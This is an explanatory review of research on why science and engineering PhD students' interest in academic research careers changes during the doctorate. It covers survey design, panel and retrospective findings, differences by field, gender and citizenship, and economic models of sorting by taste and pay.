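# How PhD students' preferences between academic and industry careers form and change

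## What a PhD student's career preference is and how it is measured

Most doctoral students in science and engineering start out wanting a university research career, but a sizeable share no longer want one by the time they finish, often after about six years. Researchers disagree about why. These students may never have cared much for academic work, they may have given up on jobs they could not get, or the training may have changed their minds. The answer matters to universities and to others who recruit from the same pool, including organisations that hire machine learning graduates for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend and stay safe as they become more capable.

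### The careers at issue

An academic research career means a university faculty post that emphasizes research. In the United States, such a post is usually tenure-track, which means the university hires an assistant professor for a trial period and then either grants a permanent position or lets the person go. The professor picks research topics, finds grant money and supervises students.

A postdoc is a temporary research job between the PhD and a faculty post, usually in someone else's laboratory. In chemistry and the other natural sciences, it is effectively required. Ganguli, Gaulé and Vuletić Čugalj (2021), in *Biased Beliefs and Entry into Scientific Careers*, call a direct move from the PhD to a tenure-track job "essentially unheard of". So a student who chooses academia at graduation is choosing a few years of low pay as a postdoc and a chance at a faculty post.

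An industry research career is a research or development job in an established firm or a startup, and many of these jobs don't require a postdoc. Government laboratories also hire PhDs to do research. In informal conversations with Sauermann and Roach (*Science PhD Career Preferences*, 2012), students associated these laboratories with job security, access to funding and fairly academic research.

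Nonprofits rarely appear in this literature. Sauermann and Roach listed five careers (research faculty, teaching faculty, and research jobs in government, established firms and startups) and left a blank for anything else. Students used the blank for nonprofit work, science writing, policy and consulting. A student drawn to a nonprofit that does alignment research would be grouped with these other write-in answers.

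### Preference, expectation, intention and outcome

A *career preference* is how attractive a student finds a career, leaving aside the chance of getting it. A *career expectation* is how likely the student thinks they, or people in their field, are to get a given kind of job. An *intention* is the career the student plans to pursue, and an *outcome* is the job the student ends up in. These can all differ for the same student, who might find being a professor very attractive, put the odds at one in ten, plan to apply to companies and end up in a government laboratory.

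Students' expectations for themselves also differ from their expectations for others. Ganguli and colleagues asked chemistry students to estimate their own chance of getting a tenure-track job at a research-intensive university and, separately, the share of graduates from their programme who get one. Estimates for graduates mostly reflect students' views of the job market. Students' estimates for themselves also reflect how they rate their own ability and how much they want the job, since a student who doesn't want to be a professor will sensibly put their own chance near zero.

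Figures on postdocs differ considerably depending on whether researchers measure students' expectations, their choices among specific job offers, or what they do after graduating. The 1,330 students in that survey put their chance of doing a postdoc at 54% on average. The researchers then described three job offers: a research job at a firm for $90,000, a postdoc at a top university for $50,000, and an assistant professorship at a top liberal arts college for $70,000. Students divided 100 points among the offers according to how likely they were to accept each, and the postdoc got 26. Of 455 respondents who had expected to graduate by 2020, 34% started a postdoc.

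Economists often infer people's preferences from what they do rather than asking them. Sauermann and Roach ask people directly, because inferring preferences from behavior works only if people had a choice. Under that method, a biologist who wanted a faculty post, failed to get one and joined a drug company would count as preferring the drug company.

### The taste for science

Much of what draws people to academic work has little to do with pay. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, takes the idea of a "taste" for science from the sociologist Robert Merton. Scientists publish their findings openly and give up formal ownership of them in return for credit for being first. This works only if scientists care about credit. If they do, they will also want the freedom to set their own priorities and stay with a topic for years, because that is how they build a claim to a discovery.

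Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, broke the taste for science into parts that a survey can measure: a desire for independence, for publishing and for recognition from peers, and an interest in basic research, which aims at fundamental insight, unlike applied research, which aims to solve a practical problem. Smirnova, Shannon and Teplitskiy (2025), in *The effect of trainee career intentions on mentor's interest in the trainee*, describe the taste slightly differently, as intellectual freedom and challenge plus engagement with the scientific community through publishing, and don't mention basic research. A student may also have some of these preferences without the others, for example caring a great deal about choosing projects but hardly at all about publishing in journals.

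Scientists who like to publish will want more money to work at a firm that forbids it. Economists use the term *compensating differential* for the pay a worker gives up for a job with attributes they like, or the extra pay they receive for one with attributes they dislike. Stern compared competing job offers made to the same biologist and found that the more scientific jobs paid less. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach sought to measure the premium each individual would demand, which can differ from the market premium. They asked 1,400 junior life scientists for their reservation wages, the lowest pay they would accept, for industry jobs that differed only in the opportunity to publish. The premiums varied widely, and some scientists seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

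### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a student pursues academia if

p(wA + v) + (1 − p)f > wI

Here p is the chance of getting a faculty job, wA is academic pay and wI is industry pay. The term v is the money value to the student of doing academic rather than industry work, apart from the difference in pay. The taste for science is a large part of v, but tenure and flexible hours also raise it, and a dislike of writing grant applications lowers it. Because v compares academia with industry, it also falls if companies start letting their researchers publish, even if the student's tastes don't change.

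The last term, f, is the value of the fallback position for someone who tried for a faculty job and failed. It is normally lower than wI because the postdoc years cost money. Ganguli and colleagues cite one estimate that a three-year postdoc cost about $60,000 in 2012, and another that a postdoc in biomedicine meant more than $200,000 in lost earnings over the first 15 years after the doctorate.

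In this invented example, wA is 100, wI is 160, f is 120 and v is 120, all in thousands of dollars a year, and p is 0.5. Trying for academia is then worth 0.5 × (100 + 120) + 0.5 × 120 = 170. This is more than 160, so the student pursues academia despite the lower pay and the even odds of failure. The table changes one number at a time.

| Case (invented numbers) | Value of trying for academia | Industry pay | Choice | Value of the faculty job itself, wA + v |
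|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 170 | 160 | Academia | 220 |
| p falls to 0.3 | 150 | 160 | Industry | 220 |
| v falls to 50 | 135 | 160 | Industry | 150 |
| wI rises to 180 | 170 | 180 | Industry | 220 |

Rearranging the inequality shows that trying for a faculty job is worthwhile only if p exceeds (wI − f)/(wA + v − f), which is 40/100, or 0.4, at the starting point. The numerator is what a student loses by trying and failing instead of taking the industry job. Scarcity deters students who prefer the faculty job only because of this loss. If they could try, fail and still take the industry job they had turned down, f would equal wI and the threshold would drop to zero.

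The main explanations for students leaving academia rely on different terms. If students sort by tastes they already hold, v differs between students when they enrol and does not change afterwards, and those with a low v go to industry, especially when wI is high. If scarce jobs drive students away, p falls as they learn about the market. If doctoral training changes what students want, v changes during the PhD. Research funding is hard to assign to one term because poor grant prospects make a faculty post both harder to get (a lower p) and less pleasant to hold (a lower v).

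The model is crude because it treats the student as indifferent to risk and reduces a decade of decisions to one. But it shows why career choices alone cannot settle the argument, because three quite different changes in the table all end with the student in industry.

### "Putting job availability aside"

The last column of the table concerns survey wording. Sauermann and Roach's question began "Putting job availability aside, how attractive do you personally find" and then listed careers, which students rated separately from 1 (extremely unattractive) to 5 (extremely attractive). Ganguli and colleagues later used the same wording with slightly different scale labels. In the model, the opening phrase sets p to 1, which removes the fallback, so the student rates a faculty job worth wA + v.

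A fall in p alone should therefore leave the rating at 220 in the example, even though the student now heads for industry. A fall in v to 50 reduces the value of the job to 150 and should lower the rating too. So if ratings drop during the PhD while academic pay holds steady, scarcity alone does not explain the drop, provided students answer the question as asked. Without the question's opening phrase, a drop could reflect a fall in either p or v. Sauermann and Roach also told respondents to think of employment after any postdocs, so that disliking the postdoc would not lower their rating of the professorship.

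Rating careers one by one is different from ranking them. If a student prefers a faculty job, higher industry pay needn't change how they rate that job, but it narrows the gap between the two careers and may change which one ranks first. The survey in *The Changing Landscape of Doctoral Education in Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics* had students rank three options, and 33.8% put research careers first. Sauermann and Roach calculated both measures from the same answers. Among life scientists, 34% called the faculty research career extremely attractive, while 53% gave it their highest rating, including ties.

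Sauermann and Roach themselves doubted whether people could set job availability aside, since some late-stage students may have realised that they were not competitive for faculty posts and "ceased to 'want' them". Psychologists have seen this happen elsewhere. *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Pedersen, 2020) summarises six experiments in which Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent randomly gave 1,304 people good or poor feedback, mostly on a practice test. Those given poor feedback expected less happiness from a later success, but when they did get a top score, they were as happy as everyone else, according to Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*. In *Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons*, Kay, Jiminez and Jost (2002) varied how likely an election result or a tuition change seemed, and people with a strong stake judged an outcome more desirable the more likely it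 seemed.

If doctoral students behave like this, a fall in p also lowers the rating and is mistaken for a fall in v. But the one direct test on PhD students points the other way. Ganguli and colleagues sent some of their respondents a link to the low historical placement rates of chemistry departments. A year later, those students had lowered their own expected chances by more than the comparison group had, yet they rated the faculty career 0.24 to 0.29 points higher than that group did on the five-point scale. Ratings in the whole sample fell by 0.29 points over the year, so the information seems to have slowed a decline more than it created new enthusiasm. The experiment was modest, with 316 students in the analysis, and does not rule out sour grapes among people who are themselves rejected. It is therefore sensible to ask about expectations separately and check whether the students whose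 ratings fall are also the ones whose expectations fall most.

Students may also not report their preferences honestly. Smirnova and colleagues cite trainees who feared that faculty would judge them for considering other careers. Their own experiment, which sent emails from a fictitious applicant to 2,442 principal investigators, found no clear penalty for an interest in industry, but the fear alone could affect students' answers. Sauermann and Roach promised confidentiality for this reason. If new students exaggerate their academic ambitions and those about to leave no longer do, a survey will show a decline that never happened.

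### Three ways to measure change

The cheapest design is the cross-sectional survey, which questions different people once and compares beginners with students near the end. Sauermann and Roach did this in 2010 with 4,109 students at 39 American universities. They counted students as early if they had not yet passed their qualifying exam, and as late if they were looking for a job or would be within a year. Differences between the groups may reflect a cohort effect, because the late group enrolled several years before the early group, perhaps in a different job market, and may have wanted different things from the start. The late group also excludes students who quit the PhD. And the comparison shows only net change, so a small difference might mean that few students changed their preferences or that many changed them in opposite directions.

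A retrospective survey asks each person to recall what they wanted at the start of the PhD. This removes the cohort effect and shows how many people moved in each direction. Among late-stage life scientists, Sauermann and Roach found that 18.3% had moved away from ranking faculty research highest and 8.7% had moved towards it, a net drop of 9.6 percentage points. But people tend to recall their past views as closer to their present ones than they were, which would make the measured change too small.

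Their recall question was also a problem because it asked how *certain* students had been that they wanted to pursue each career. Certainty is closer to an intention than to a preference, since a first-year student can find a government job attractive without being at all certain of wanting one. The question also didn't tell students to ignore job availability. This may explain why government research gained 10.9 points among life scientists in the recall comparison, while the early and late groups showed no significant difference.

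Retrospective surveys also miss people who have already left academia. *Transforming U.S. Particle Physics Education* (2022) compared the careers physicists had intended at the start of graduate school with their current intentions. It warned to expect few industry answers from postdocs and senior scholars, because those who had gone into industry were no longer there to be surveyed.

In a panel survey, researchers question the same people at two or more points in time, which deals with both cohort effects and faulty recall. Dropout between waves is a persistent problem. Of the 1,330 chemistry students who answered Ganguli and colleagues in 2017, 500 answered again a year later. Foreign students were 13 percentage points less likely than Americans to answer again, and second-years were 23 points more likely than students in their fourth year or beyond. Researchers can adjust for traits like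 these, but not for a change in preference that itself makes someone skip the second survey. Outside events are also a problem. If universities freeze hiring between waves, researchers following a single cohort cannot separate the effect of the freeze from the effect of further training.

Two waves can also miss what happens in between. Jones, Hijara and colleagues (2026), in *Becoming Biomedical Faculty*, interviewed biomedical trainees every year and analysed 40 who eventually obtained research faculty posts. Twenty-one had intended to all along and 12 grew into the idea, but seven dropped the goal for a time and came back to it. A two-wave panel would have recorded those seven as steady or as lost, depending on when the questionnaires arrived. (Everyone in the group became a professor, so the proportions say nothing about PhD students in general.)

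A panel survey also doesn't establish what caused what. A student may lose interest in basic research and then in academia, or may decide on industry first and then play down the value of basic research. The answers to two questionnaires three years apart would look the same in either case.

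## How far interest in academic careers falls, and among whom

At large American research universities, the share of science and engineering PhD students who found an academic research career attractive fell from 80% early in the PhD to 60% three years later. This finding comes from a panel survey run from 2010 to 2013, which is the most direct measurement of the change. Other studies report smaller falls, and in a large international survey from 2025, slightly more students had gained interest in academic research than had lost it. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions asked and the students surveyed.

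### Early and late students in 2010

Sauermann and Roach surveyed 4,109 PhD students in 2010, of whom 59% were in the life sciences, 23% in physics and 18% in chemistry. They classed 26% as early-stage and 36% as late-stage. The students came from 39 universities that produced about 40% of American science and engineering PhDs in 2009. All 39 were large and highly ranked, so the results may not hold for smaller programmes. About 30% of the people contacted directly finished the survey.

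| Field | Gave faculty research their highest rating (early → late) | Called it unattractive or extremely unattractive (early → late) | Net change in highest ratings, as late students recalled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 57% → 50% | 11% → 21% | −9.6 points |
| Chemistry | 45% → 32% | 22% → 38% | −5.0 points |
| Physics | 60% → 53% | 7% → 14% | −12.8 points |

The rise in "unattractive" ratings of the faculty job is the more informative result, because it does not depend on how attractive other careers seem. In chemistry, 23% of early students and 37% of late students found an industry career extremely attractive. But late students were also more likely to call the faculty job itself unattractive, about twice as likely in the life sciences and physics.

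Students' recalled changes also show falling interest in academia, but they rank the fields differently. Chemistry has the widest gap between early and late students but the smallest recalled change, while in physics the recalled change is larger than the gap. The chemistry result may reflect a cohort effect, if the late students were less interested in academia at enrollment than the early students were. Students may also have answered the recall question, which refers to certainty, differently in a field where many expect to go into industry.

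### The same students three years later

In February 2013, the two researchers again surveyed the students who had been in the first or second year of a PhD when they responded in 2010. Forty percent replied, giving a panel of 854 students who were now in their fourth or fifth year, 85% of whom expected to graduate that year or the next. Because 30% had responded to the first survey, the panel includes roughly one in eight of the students originally approached. US citizens and second-years were more likely to reply the second time. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that the students who replied and those who didn't had reported similar career interests in 2010.

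Students answered the same question both times and were again told to put job availability aside. The researchers counted students as interested if they rated the faculty research career "attractive" or "extremely attractive", and as not interested if they chose any of the three lower ratings. 55% of students were interested both times, 25% lost interest, 5% gained it, and 15% were not interested either time.

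| Field | Students | Interested early | Interested late | Lost interest | Gained interest | Of those interested early, share who lost interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 313 | 83% | 63% | 25% | 4% | 30% |
| Chemistry | 107 | 60% | 38% | 30% | 8% | 50% |
| Physics | 154 | 92% | 70% | 26% | 4% | 28% |
| Engineering | 193 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 6% | 32% |
| Computer science | 87 | 80% | 73% | 15% | 8% | 19% |
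| All fields | 854 | 80% | 60% | 25% | 5% | 31% |

Interest fell by 22 percentage points in both chemistry and physics, but from very different starting levels. Nearly all physics students began the PhD interested in academic research, and 70% still were near the end. Among chemistry students, 32% weren't interested at either point, and half of those who started out interested had lost interest three years later. Interest fell least in computer science, but there were only 87 computer science students, so the 15% who lost interest were about 13 people.

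### A divergence

The average rating in the panel fell by 0.55 on the five-point scale, and nearly all of that decline came from the quarter of students who lost interest. Their average rating dropped from 4.3 to 2.2, enough to lower the panel average by about 0.53. Two-thirds of them rated the faculty career unattractive or extremely unattractive in the later survey. The average among students who stayed interested went from 4.5 to 4.4, and about 43% of the panel gave exactly the same rating in both years.

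For this reason, the researchers describe a divergence between two groups rather than a general loss of interest. They acknowledge that part of the contrast results from how the groups were defined. Students counted as staying interested only if they answered 4 or 5 both times, so that group's average could hardly fall. The size of the other group's decline is better evidence. If most of those students had moved only from "attractive" to "neither attractive nor unattractive", the label "lost interest" would describe a one-point change, and some of those changes would be noise in how people fill in surveys.

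Students who were keener at the start were more likely to stay interested. Of those who had called the faculty career extremely attractive in 2010, 22% lost interest, against nearly 40% of those who had called it merely attractive. So even among the most enthusiastic beginners, more than one in five had changed their minds by the fourth or fifth year. (The researchers went on to test whether job prospects, work preferences or self-rated ability explained who did.)

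### Gender and citizenship

At the start, 75% of women in the panel were interested in academic research, compared with 83% of men. Similar shares then lost interest (25% of women and 24% of men), so the gap was still eight points in 2013. A larger share of women than men were interested at neither point (19% against 12%). Although the overall gap was stable, it shifted from unmarried to married students. Early in the PhD, unmarried men rated the faculty career higher than unmarried women did, while married men and women did not differ significantly. Three years later, unmarried men and women no longer differed, but married women rated the faculty career lower than married men did.

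Two retrospective surveys suggest that women's interest also falls faster. Gibbs, McGready and colleagues (2014), in *Biomedical Science Ph.D. Career Interest Patterns by Race/Ethnicity and Gender*, asked 1,500 American biomedical scientists who had graduated between 2007 and 2012 to recall their interest in various careers and rate it from 1 to 5. Average interest in a faculty post at a research university fell from 3.47 at the start of the PhD to 2.93 at the end. The drop was 0.42 points for white and Asian men, 0.62 for white and Asian women, and 0.75 for both men and women from underrepresented minorities. Only the difference between minority women and white and Asian men was statistically significant. Ullrich, Ogawa and Jones-London (2021), in *Factors That Influence Career Choice among Different Populations of Neuroscience Trainees*, surveyed 1,479 neuroscientists who had applied for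 funding from a US health institute or trained on its grants. Women recalled less interest than men in research faculty posts at the start, and their interest fell faster.

These results may conflict with the panel less than they seem to. A woman who moves from "extremely attractive" to "attractive" lowers the average rating, but the panel counts her as interested both times. With 500 men and 345 women, the panel could also have missed a true difference of five or six percentage points in the share losing interest. But both retrospective surveys asked people to recall the start of their PhD, sometimes more than a decade later. Gibbs and colleagues also recruited partly through mailing lists for science policy professionals and asked participants to pass the survey on, which probably oversampled people who had left research. Women's lower starting interest is well supported, but whether their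 interest declines faster is not settled.

Citizenship made a bigger difference than gender. Foreign students were only slightly more interested at the start (84% against 79% of US citizens), but 16% of them lost interest, compared with 27% of US citizens. By 2013 the faculty research career still appealed to 73% of foreign students and 57% of US citizens. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for field, university and personal characteristics, and they left explaining it to future work. Foreign students were also less likely to answer the second survey, so they are underrepresented in the panel, which probably overstates the overall loss of interest by a percentage point or two.

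### Why some studies find almost no decline

An older survey found more movement in both directions. For *At Cross Purposes*, Golde and Dore (2001) surveyed 4,114 American doctoral students in 1999, with a response rate of 42.3%. The students were in their third year or beyond, in 11 arts and sciences disciplines. Since starting the PhD, 35.4% had become less interested in being a professor and 21.1% had become more interested. Interest had fallen among 43% of students in the biological sciences, 40% in the physical sciences, 32% in the social sciences and 29% in the humanities. Current interest varied even more by discipline. In philosophy, 76% of students said they definitely wanted to be professors, compared with 27% in molecular biology and 20% in chemistry.

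The 21.1% in the Pew survey is not directly comparable with the 5% who gained interest in the later panel. The Pew figure includes students who were fairly keen on academia when they enrolled and became very keen, whereas the panel counted such students as interested both times. The Pew question also covered any professorship, including at a teaching college, and did not ask students to ignore the job market.

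Studies that ask for a single career goal find smaller falls still. Vanderbilt University surveys its biomedical PhD students within about three weeks of their thesis defence, and 90% respond, so self-selection within the university should be small. Brown, Meyers and colleagues (2023) analysed 944 of these surveys in *From goal to outcome*. When they finished, 294 students (31%) had academic research as their main long-term goal, compared with 363 (38%) who recalled having that goal when they started. The net fall was modest because, although 172 students gave up the goal, 103 others adopted it. Among those who adopted it, 43 had started the PhD with no definite goal and 34 had planned to teach.

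Wood, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *The National Longitudinal Study of Young Life Scientists*, did not need to rely on memory. They interviewed 147 biomedical students every year from the start of the PhD to graduation and coded the career each one would pursue if they had to begin at that moment. Academic research was the first choice of 42 students at the start and 39 at the end, but only 20 people were in both groups. The average student changed intention nearly three times. Wood and colleagues conclude that there is no general shift away from academia, and they criticise earlier surveys for asking people to recall their views and for using vague measures such as "attractiveness". The complaint about recall does not apply to the 2010–2013 panel, which asked the same question at both points. The complaint about attractiveness has more force, because the choice of measure has a large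 effect on the result:

| Study and measure | At the start | Of those, share who left | Of the others, share who joined | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 panel: finds faculty research attractive | 80% | 31% | 25% | 60% |
| Brown and colleagues: main long-term goal | 38% | 47% | 18% | 31% |
| Wood and colleagues: first-choice intention | 29% | 52% | 18% | 27% |

Students who started out interested in academic research were more likely to abandon it in the two studies with smaller net falls than in the panel. Overall interest held up in those two studies because many students began with other plans, and a modest fraction of them switched to academic research, replacing most of those who left. In the panel, four in five students started out interested, so only the remaining fifth could switch to it. Net falls of 20 points and two points can therefore come from fairly similar amounts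 of switching.

It also follows that many new students find the faculty career attractive without having chosen it. Some of the early enthusiasm in the panel may have been of this kind, since rating a career as attractive doesn't commit a student to it. *A Retrospective Analysis of Career Outcomes in Neuroscience*, based on 781 neuroscientists who had completed their training, similarly calls academia a "default path" for incoming PhD students. The comparison between the falls has limits, though, because the two smaller ones come from biomedicine alone, and because an intention depends partly on the chance of getting the job, which the panel's question was meant to exclude. In the interviews, 35 of the 147 students had no single first choice at graduation, and 11 of those were still considering academic research.

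### Nature's 2025 survey

*Nature* surveyed 3,785 PhD students in 107 countries in May and June 2025. *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape* (Powell, 2025) reports that 52% ranked academia first among the sectors they would ultimately like to work in, up from 48% in 2022. Industry came second with 24%, down from 28%. Of the students surveyed, 37% said they had become more likely to pursue an academic research career since starting the PhD, and 34% said they had become less likely.

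This does not necessarily contradict the American panel, because Nature's question about likelihood mixes several kinds of change, including changes in students' perceived chance of success. A student who always wanted to be a professor can truthfully answer "more likely" after publishing a strong paper, and one who never wanted an academic career can answer "less likely" after accepting a job at a company. The panel would record no change for either of them, because their interest in an academic career is the same as before. Even with a perfectly representative sample, answers to Nature's question could be close to balanced while the share of students who find academic research attractive fell.

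Nature's respondents also chose to take part. Students who follow a scientific journal and take the time to answer its survey are probably more attached to research than the average PhD student, and those who have quit are missing. Self-selection also makes the trend since 2022 hard to interpret. Satisfaction with the PhD rose from 62% to 75% over the same three years, so interest in academia may have risen because students became more satisfied or because a more satisfied group answered. The survey included students at every stage, and those in their first years have had little time to change their minds.

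Geography may also matter, since only 15% of the respondents were studying in the United States. If students elsewhere resemble the panel's foreign students more than its Americans, a worldwide sample should show less decline, though foreigners who moved to America for a PhD are hardly typical of students in their home countries. Levels of interest differ at least between national surveys. In Germany, the share of doctoral candidates who wanted to continue in academia fell from 21% in 2021 to 18% in 2023, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *How doctoral candidates experience crises*. Both figures are far below Nature's 52%, but they compare two years, so they do not show how much a given student's interest changes during the doctorate.

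Local events can also affect interest in academic careers. In March 2025, during cuts and disputes over US science funding, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur asked 916 American biomedical PhD students and postdocs what their plans were then and had been six months earlier, according to the AAU, an association of research universities. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) reports that a third of those who had been likely to pursue academia no longer were. A shift of that size among American students would barely change Nature's global totals.

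The panel is better evidence of how preferences change during an American PhD, despite its age, because it tracked individuals and measured their preferences apart from job prospects. Nature's survey is more recent and far broader, and it shows that academia remains the most popular single destination among its respondents.

### The United Kingdom

The apparent steep decline in British students' interest in academic careers is unreliable because the surveys asked different questions. *More than academia*, Fawcett's 2026 report for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a UK think tank, analysed the 201 UK-based students in Nature's 2025 survey. Academia was the first choice of 46% and industry of 31%. In the equivalent 2019 survey, 67% of UK students said they were likely or very likely to pursue academic research. The report gives the 2017 figure as 75% in one place and nearly 80% in another.

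But in 2019 students rated each career separately, and 64% of them also said they were likely or very likely to consider industry research, so many must have been open to both industry and academia. In 2025 they had to put one sector first, which would have lowered academia's share even if nobody had changed their mind. Fawcett urges caution when comparing results from the two formats.

The question about change since the start of the PhD allows a closer comparison. In 2019, 33% of UK students said they had become more likely to pursue a research career and 32% less likely. In 2025, 32% said they had become more likely to pursue an academic career and 36% less likely. The four-point rise in "less likely" could easily be chance, because even a random sample of 201 people has a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points on figures of this size, and these respondents selected themselves,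 which adds further uncertainty.

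## The view that students sort by tastes they already hold

One explanation for why students leave academia is that it never offered what they wanted most. Students differ from the start in how much they value independence, publishing, basic research and pay, and after graduating they go to the sector that fits. In the simple model, a student's v is fixed, and if it is low enough, industry pay exceeds the full value of the faculty job, so even a guaranteed professorship would not keep that student in academia. On this view, a biologist who joins a drug company has found the right job, and that choice is no reason to change the PhD.

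There is strong evidence that tastes guide scientists into jobs, but much weaker evidence that scientists already held those tastes when they enrolled, because researchers have mostly measured tastes late in the PhD or after it.

### What students who prefer industry want

For *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann surveyed more than 400 science and engineering PhD students at three universities. Students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred academia. They also cared more about salary and access to resources, and were more interested in downstream work, the later stages of turning research into products. Some students may care about resources because they are interested in research and want to run experiments that need an expensive laboratory.

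Some economic theories assume that all scientists have the same taste for freedom and publishing. If they did, firms would have to pay every researcher extra to give these up. Sauermann and Stephan (2010), in *Twins or Strangers?*, point out that firms can pay a smaller premium if the scientists who go into industry care less about these things.

Among working scientists, the differences in taste between sectors are fairly small. *Industry or Academia, Basic or Applied?* (Agarwal and Ohyama, 2012) uses a US government survey of people with science and engineering doctorates. In 2001 and 2003, respondents rated the importance of nine job features from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important).

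| Career | Average salary, 1995–2006 (1995 dollars) | Importance of salary | Importance of independence | Importance of contributing to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research in academia | $55,285 | 3.39 | 3.76 | 3.56 |
| Applied research in academia | $59,236 | 3.38 | 3.75 | 3.53 |
| Basic research in industry | $74,365 | 3.50 | 3.63 | 3.31 |
| Applied research in industry | $78,632 | 3.45 | 3.60 | 3.32 |

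Academics rated independence about 0.15 points higher than industrial scientists did, and salary about 0.07 points lower. The largest difference was in contributing to society, which is not usually part of the taste for science. In a regression on 7,466 scientists, those who rated salary one point higher were 12 percentage points less likely to work in academia. Those who rated independence one point higher were 10 percentage points more likely to work there, and those who rated contributing to society one point higher were 11 percentage points more likely. The importance of intellectual challenge made no significant difference until the researchers also accounted for actual salary. Overall, the regression distinguished poorly between academics and industrial scientists (its pseudo R-squared, a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was 0.06).

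One reason for the overlap may be that industrial research offers much of what academics value. In Sauermann and Stephan's sample of more than 5,000 life and physical scientists, over half of those in industry were "very satisfied" with their independence, and 60% had published in the previous five years. Many of the differences between the sectors were smaller in the life sciences than in the physical sciences. A student who wants a fair amount of freedom and an occasional paper might therefore be content in either sector, and might choose between them based on pay or location.

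### Sorting by ability and taste

If academics earn less than industrial scientists, they may be accepting lower pay for work they like, or they may be less productive in ways that employers reward. Agarwal and Ohyama built a model that allows for both. Scientists in the model differ in ability, a, and in taste, τ, which is 1 for those who value the non-monetary side of academic work and 0 for everyone else. They choose among the four careers in the table, while universities and firms compete for the ablest scientists. In simplified notation, a scientist who works without a partner produces new knowledge and earns pay according to

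new knowledge = k × a × (lH)^α

pay = w(1 − l)H

H is the knowledge the scientist has built up, l is the share of working time spent adding to it, k is the equipment and other physical capital the employer provides, and w is the rate of pay. The exponent α lies between 0 and ½, so doubling the input produces less than twice as much new knowledge. Employers pay only for the time scientists spend turning what they know into results, so learning lowers income now and raises it later.

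In the model, a better laboratory benefits the ablest scientists most, because ability and laboratory resources multiply each other, so the ablest scientists end up in the best laboratories. American universities spent about $140,000 per basic scientist and $60,000 per applied scientist in 2003, so the model predicts that abler academics go into basic research. Firms spent more on applied scientists ($100,000 each, compared with $60,000 per basic scientist). But basic and applied scientists in industry work together and benefit from each other's equipment, so the model predicts that they don't sort between the two types of research by ability.

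The choice between sectors then comes down to a difference in lifetime value:

industry − academia = G − τx

G is the extra money a scientist earns in industry from working with a well-matched colleague, and x is the value of academia's non-monetary benefits, much like v in the simpler model. A scientist with no taste for those benefits goes to industry whenever G is positive. A scientist with that taste stays in academia if x is greater than G. G is largest for very able scientists with good equipment, so they give up the most money by staying in academia.

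The model also predicts that, in academia, basic scientists' pay starts lower than applied scientists' pay but grows faster. Basic scientists spend more time learning because their better equipment makes that time more productive. Suppose both start with H equal to 100 and w equal to 1, but the basic scientist spends 40% of the time learning and the applied scientist 20%. The basic scientist then starts on 60 and the applied scientist on 80. In industry, basic and applied scientists should have similar pay throughout their careers.

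Agarwal and Ohyama tested these predictions on 33,776 observations from 1995 to 2006 and found support for most of them. Academics who had received a grant during the PhD were 13 percentage points more likely to do basic than applied research, while in industry the grant made no significant difference. Early in a career, an extra year of experience was associated with about 6% more pay for basic academics and 4% for applied academics. Basic academics started on the lowest pay of the four groups and caught up with industrial scientists only towards the very end of their careers. In industry, the pay of basic and applied scientists followed statistically indistinguishable paths. One prediction failed in the physical sciences, where basic academics did not start on lower pay than applied ones.

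Some of these patterns have other possible explanations. The sample includes postdocs, whose low salaries could by themselves produce a low start and a steep rise among basic academics. A doctoral grant may also reflect an interest in basic research as well as ability. And the model cannot show whether tastes are fixed, because it assumes that they are. Its scientists know their tastes and future earnings from the beginning and never change careers. (The assumption about changing careers is fairly realistic once people have jobs, since 97% of the scientists did not switch between academia and industry.)

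### Several offers to the same scientist

Averaged over basic and applied research, the academics in the table earned about 27% less than the industrial scientists. This gap partly reflects differences in equipment, experience and ability, as well as the inclusion of postdocs in the sample. A good estimate of how much pay scientists give up for academic work needs to compare what the same person could earn in different jobs.

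The problem also arises within industry. Suppose an able scientist has an offer of $100,000 from a firm that lets its researchers publish and $110,000 from a firm that doesn't. A less able scientist has offers of $70,000 and $80,000 from the same two kinds of firm. If the able scientist chooses the firm that allows publishing and the other chooses the firm that doesn't, a salary survey will show $100,000 where publishing is allowed and $80,000 where it isn't. Jobs that allow publishing then seem to pay $20,000 more, although each scientist would have to accept $10,000 less to take one.

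Stern avoided this mistake by comparing competing offers to the same biologist. He gave each biologist a fixed effect, a separate baseline in the regression, so that only differences between one person's offers could affect the result. His finding that more scientific jobs paid less depended on including these fixed effects. The pattern also held among non-academic offers alone, so it does not come only from universities paying less than companies.

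Unlike a survey of accepted jobs, the comparison rules out differences in ability between scientists, at least as employers perceive them, but it does not rule out other differences between the jobs. A firm that encourages publishing might also offer more security or a better location, and a biologist might accept less money for those. The scientists were postdocs at top research institutions who had already accepted several years of low pay to do research, so they probably had a stronger taste for science than the average PhD student.

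Starting offers are also a poor guide to lifetime earnings. Agarwal and Ohyama found that basic scientists in industry earned about as much as applied scientists for most of their careers. They suggest that Stern's discount may apply only to the first few years. If so, part of the pay that scientists appear to give up for pleasant work may be an investment in higher earnings later.

### The price of publishing for each student

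Reservation wages show how much salary each student would give up to be able to publish. A student who would accept no less than $95,000 without publishing and $85,000 with it values publishing at $10,000. A student who gives the same figure for both jobs values it at zero, and one who finds publishing a burden may give it a negative value. Because the two jobs are otherwise identical, a better location or more job security cannot explain the difference, as it might with real offers. The weakness is that students can state a high value in a survey without having to turn down any money.

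In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) asked more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about to enter the job market how much pay they would want in return for giving up publishing. Some would not give it up for almost any salary, but over a third of those most likely to look for research jobs in industry would do so without extra pay. This is strong evidence of sorting, because many of the students heading for industry lose little by going there.

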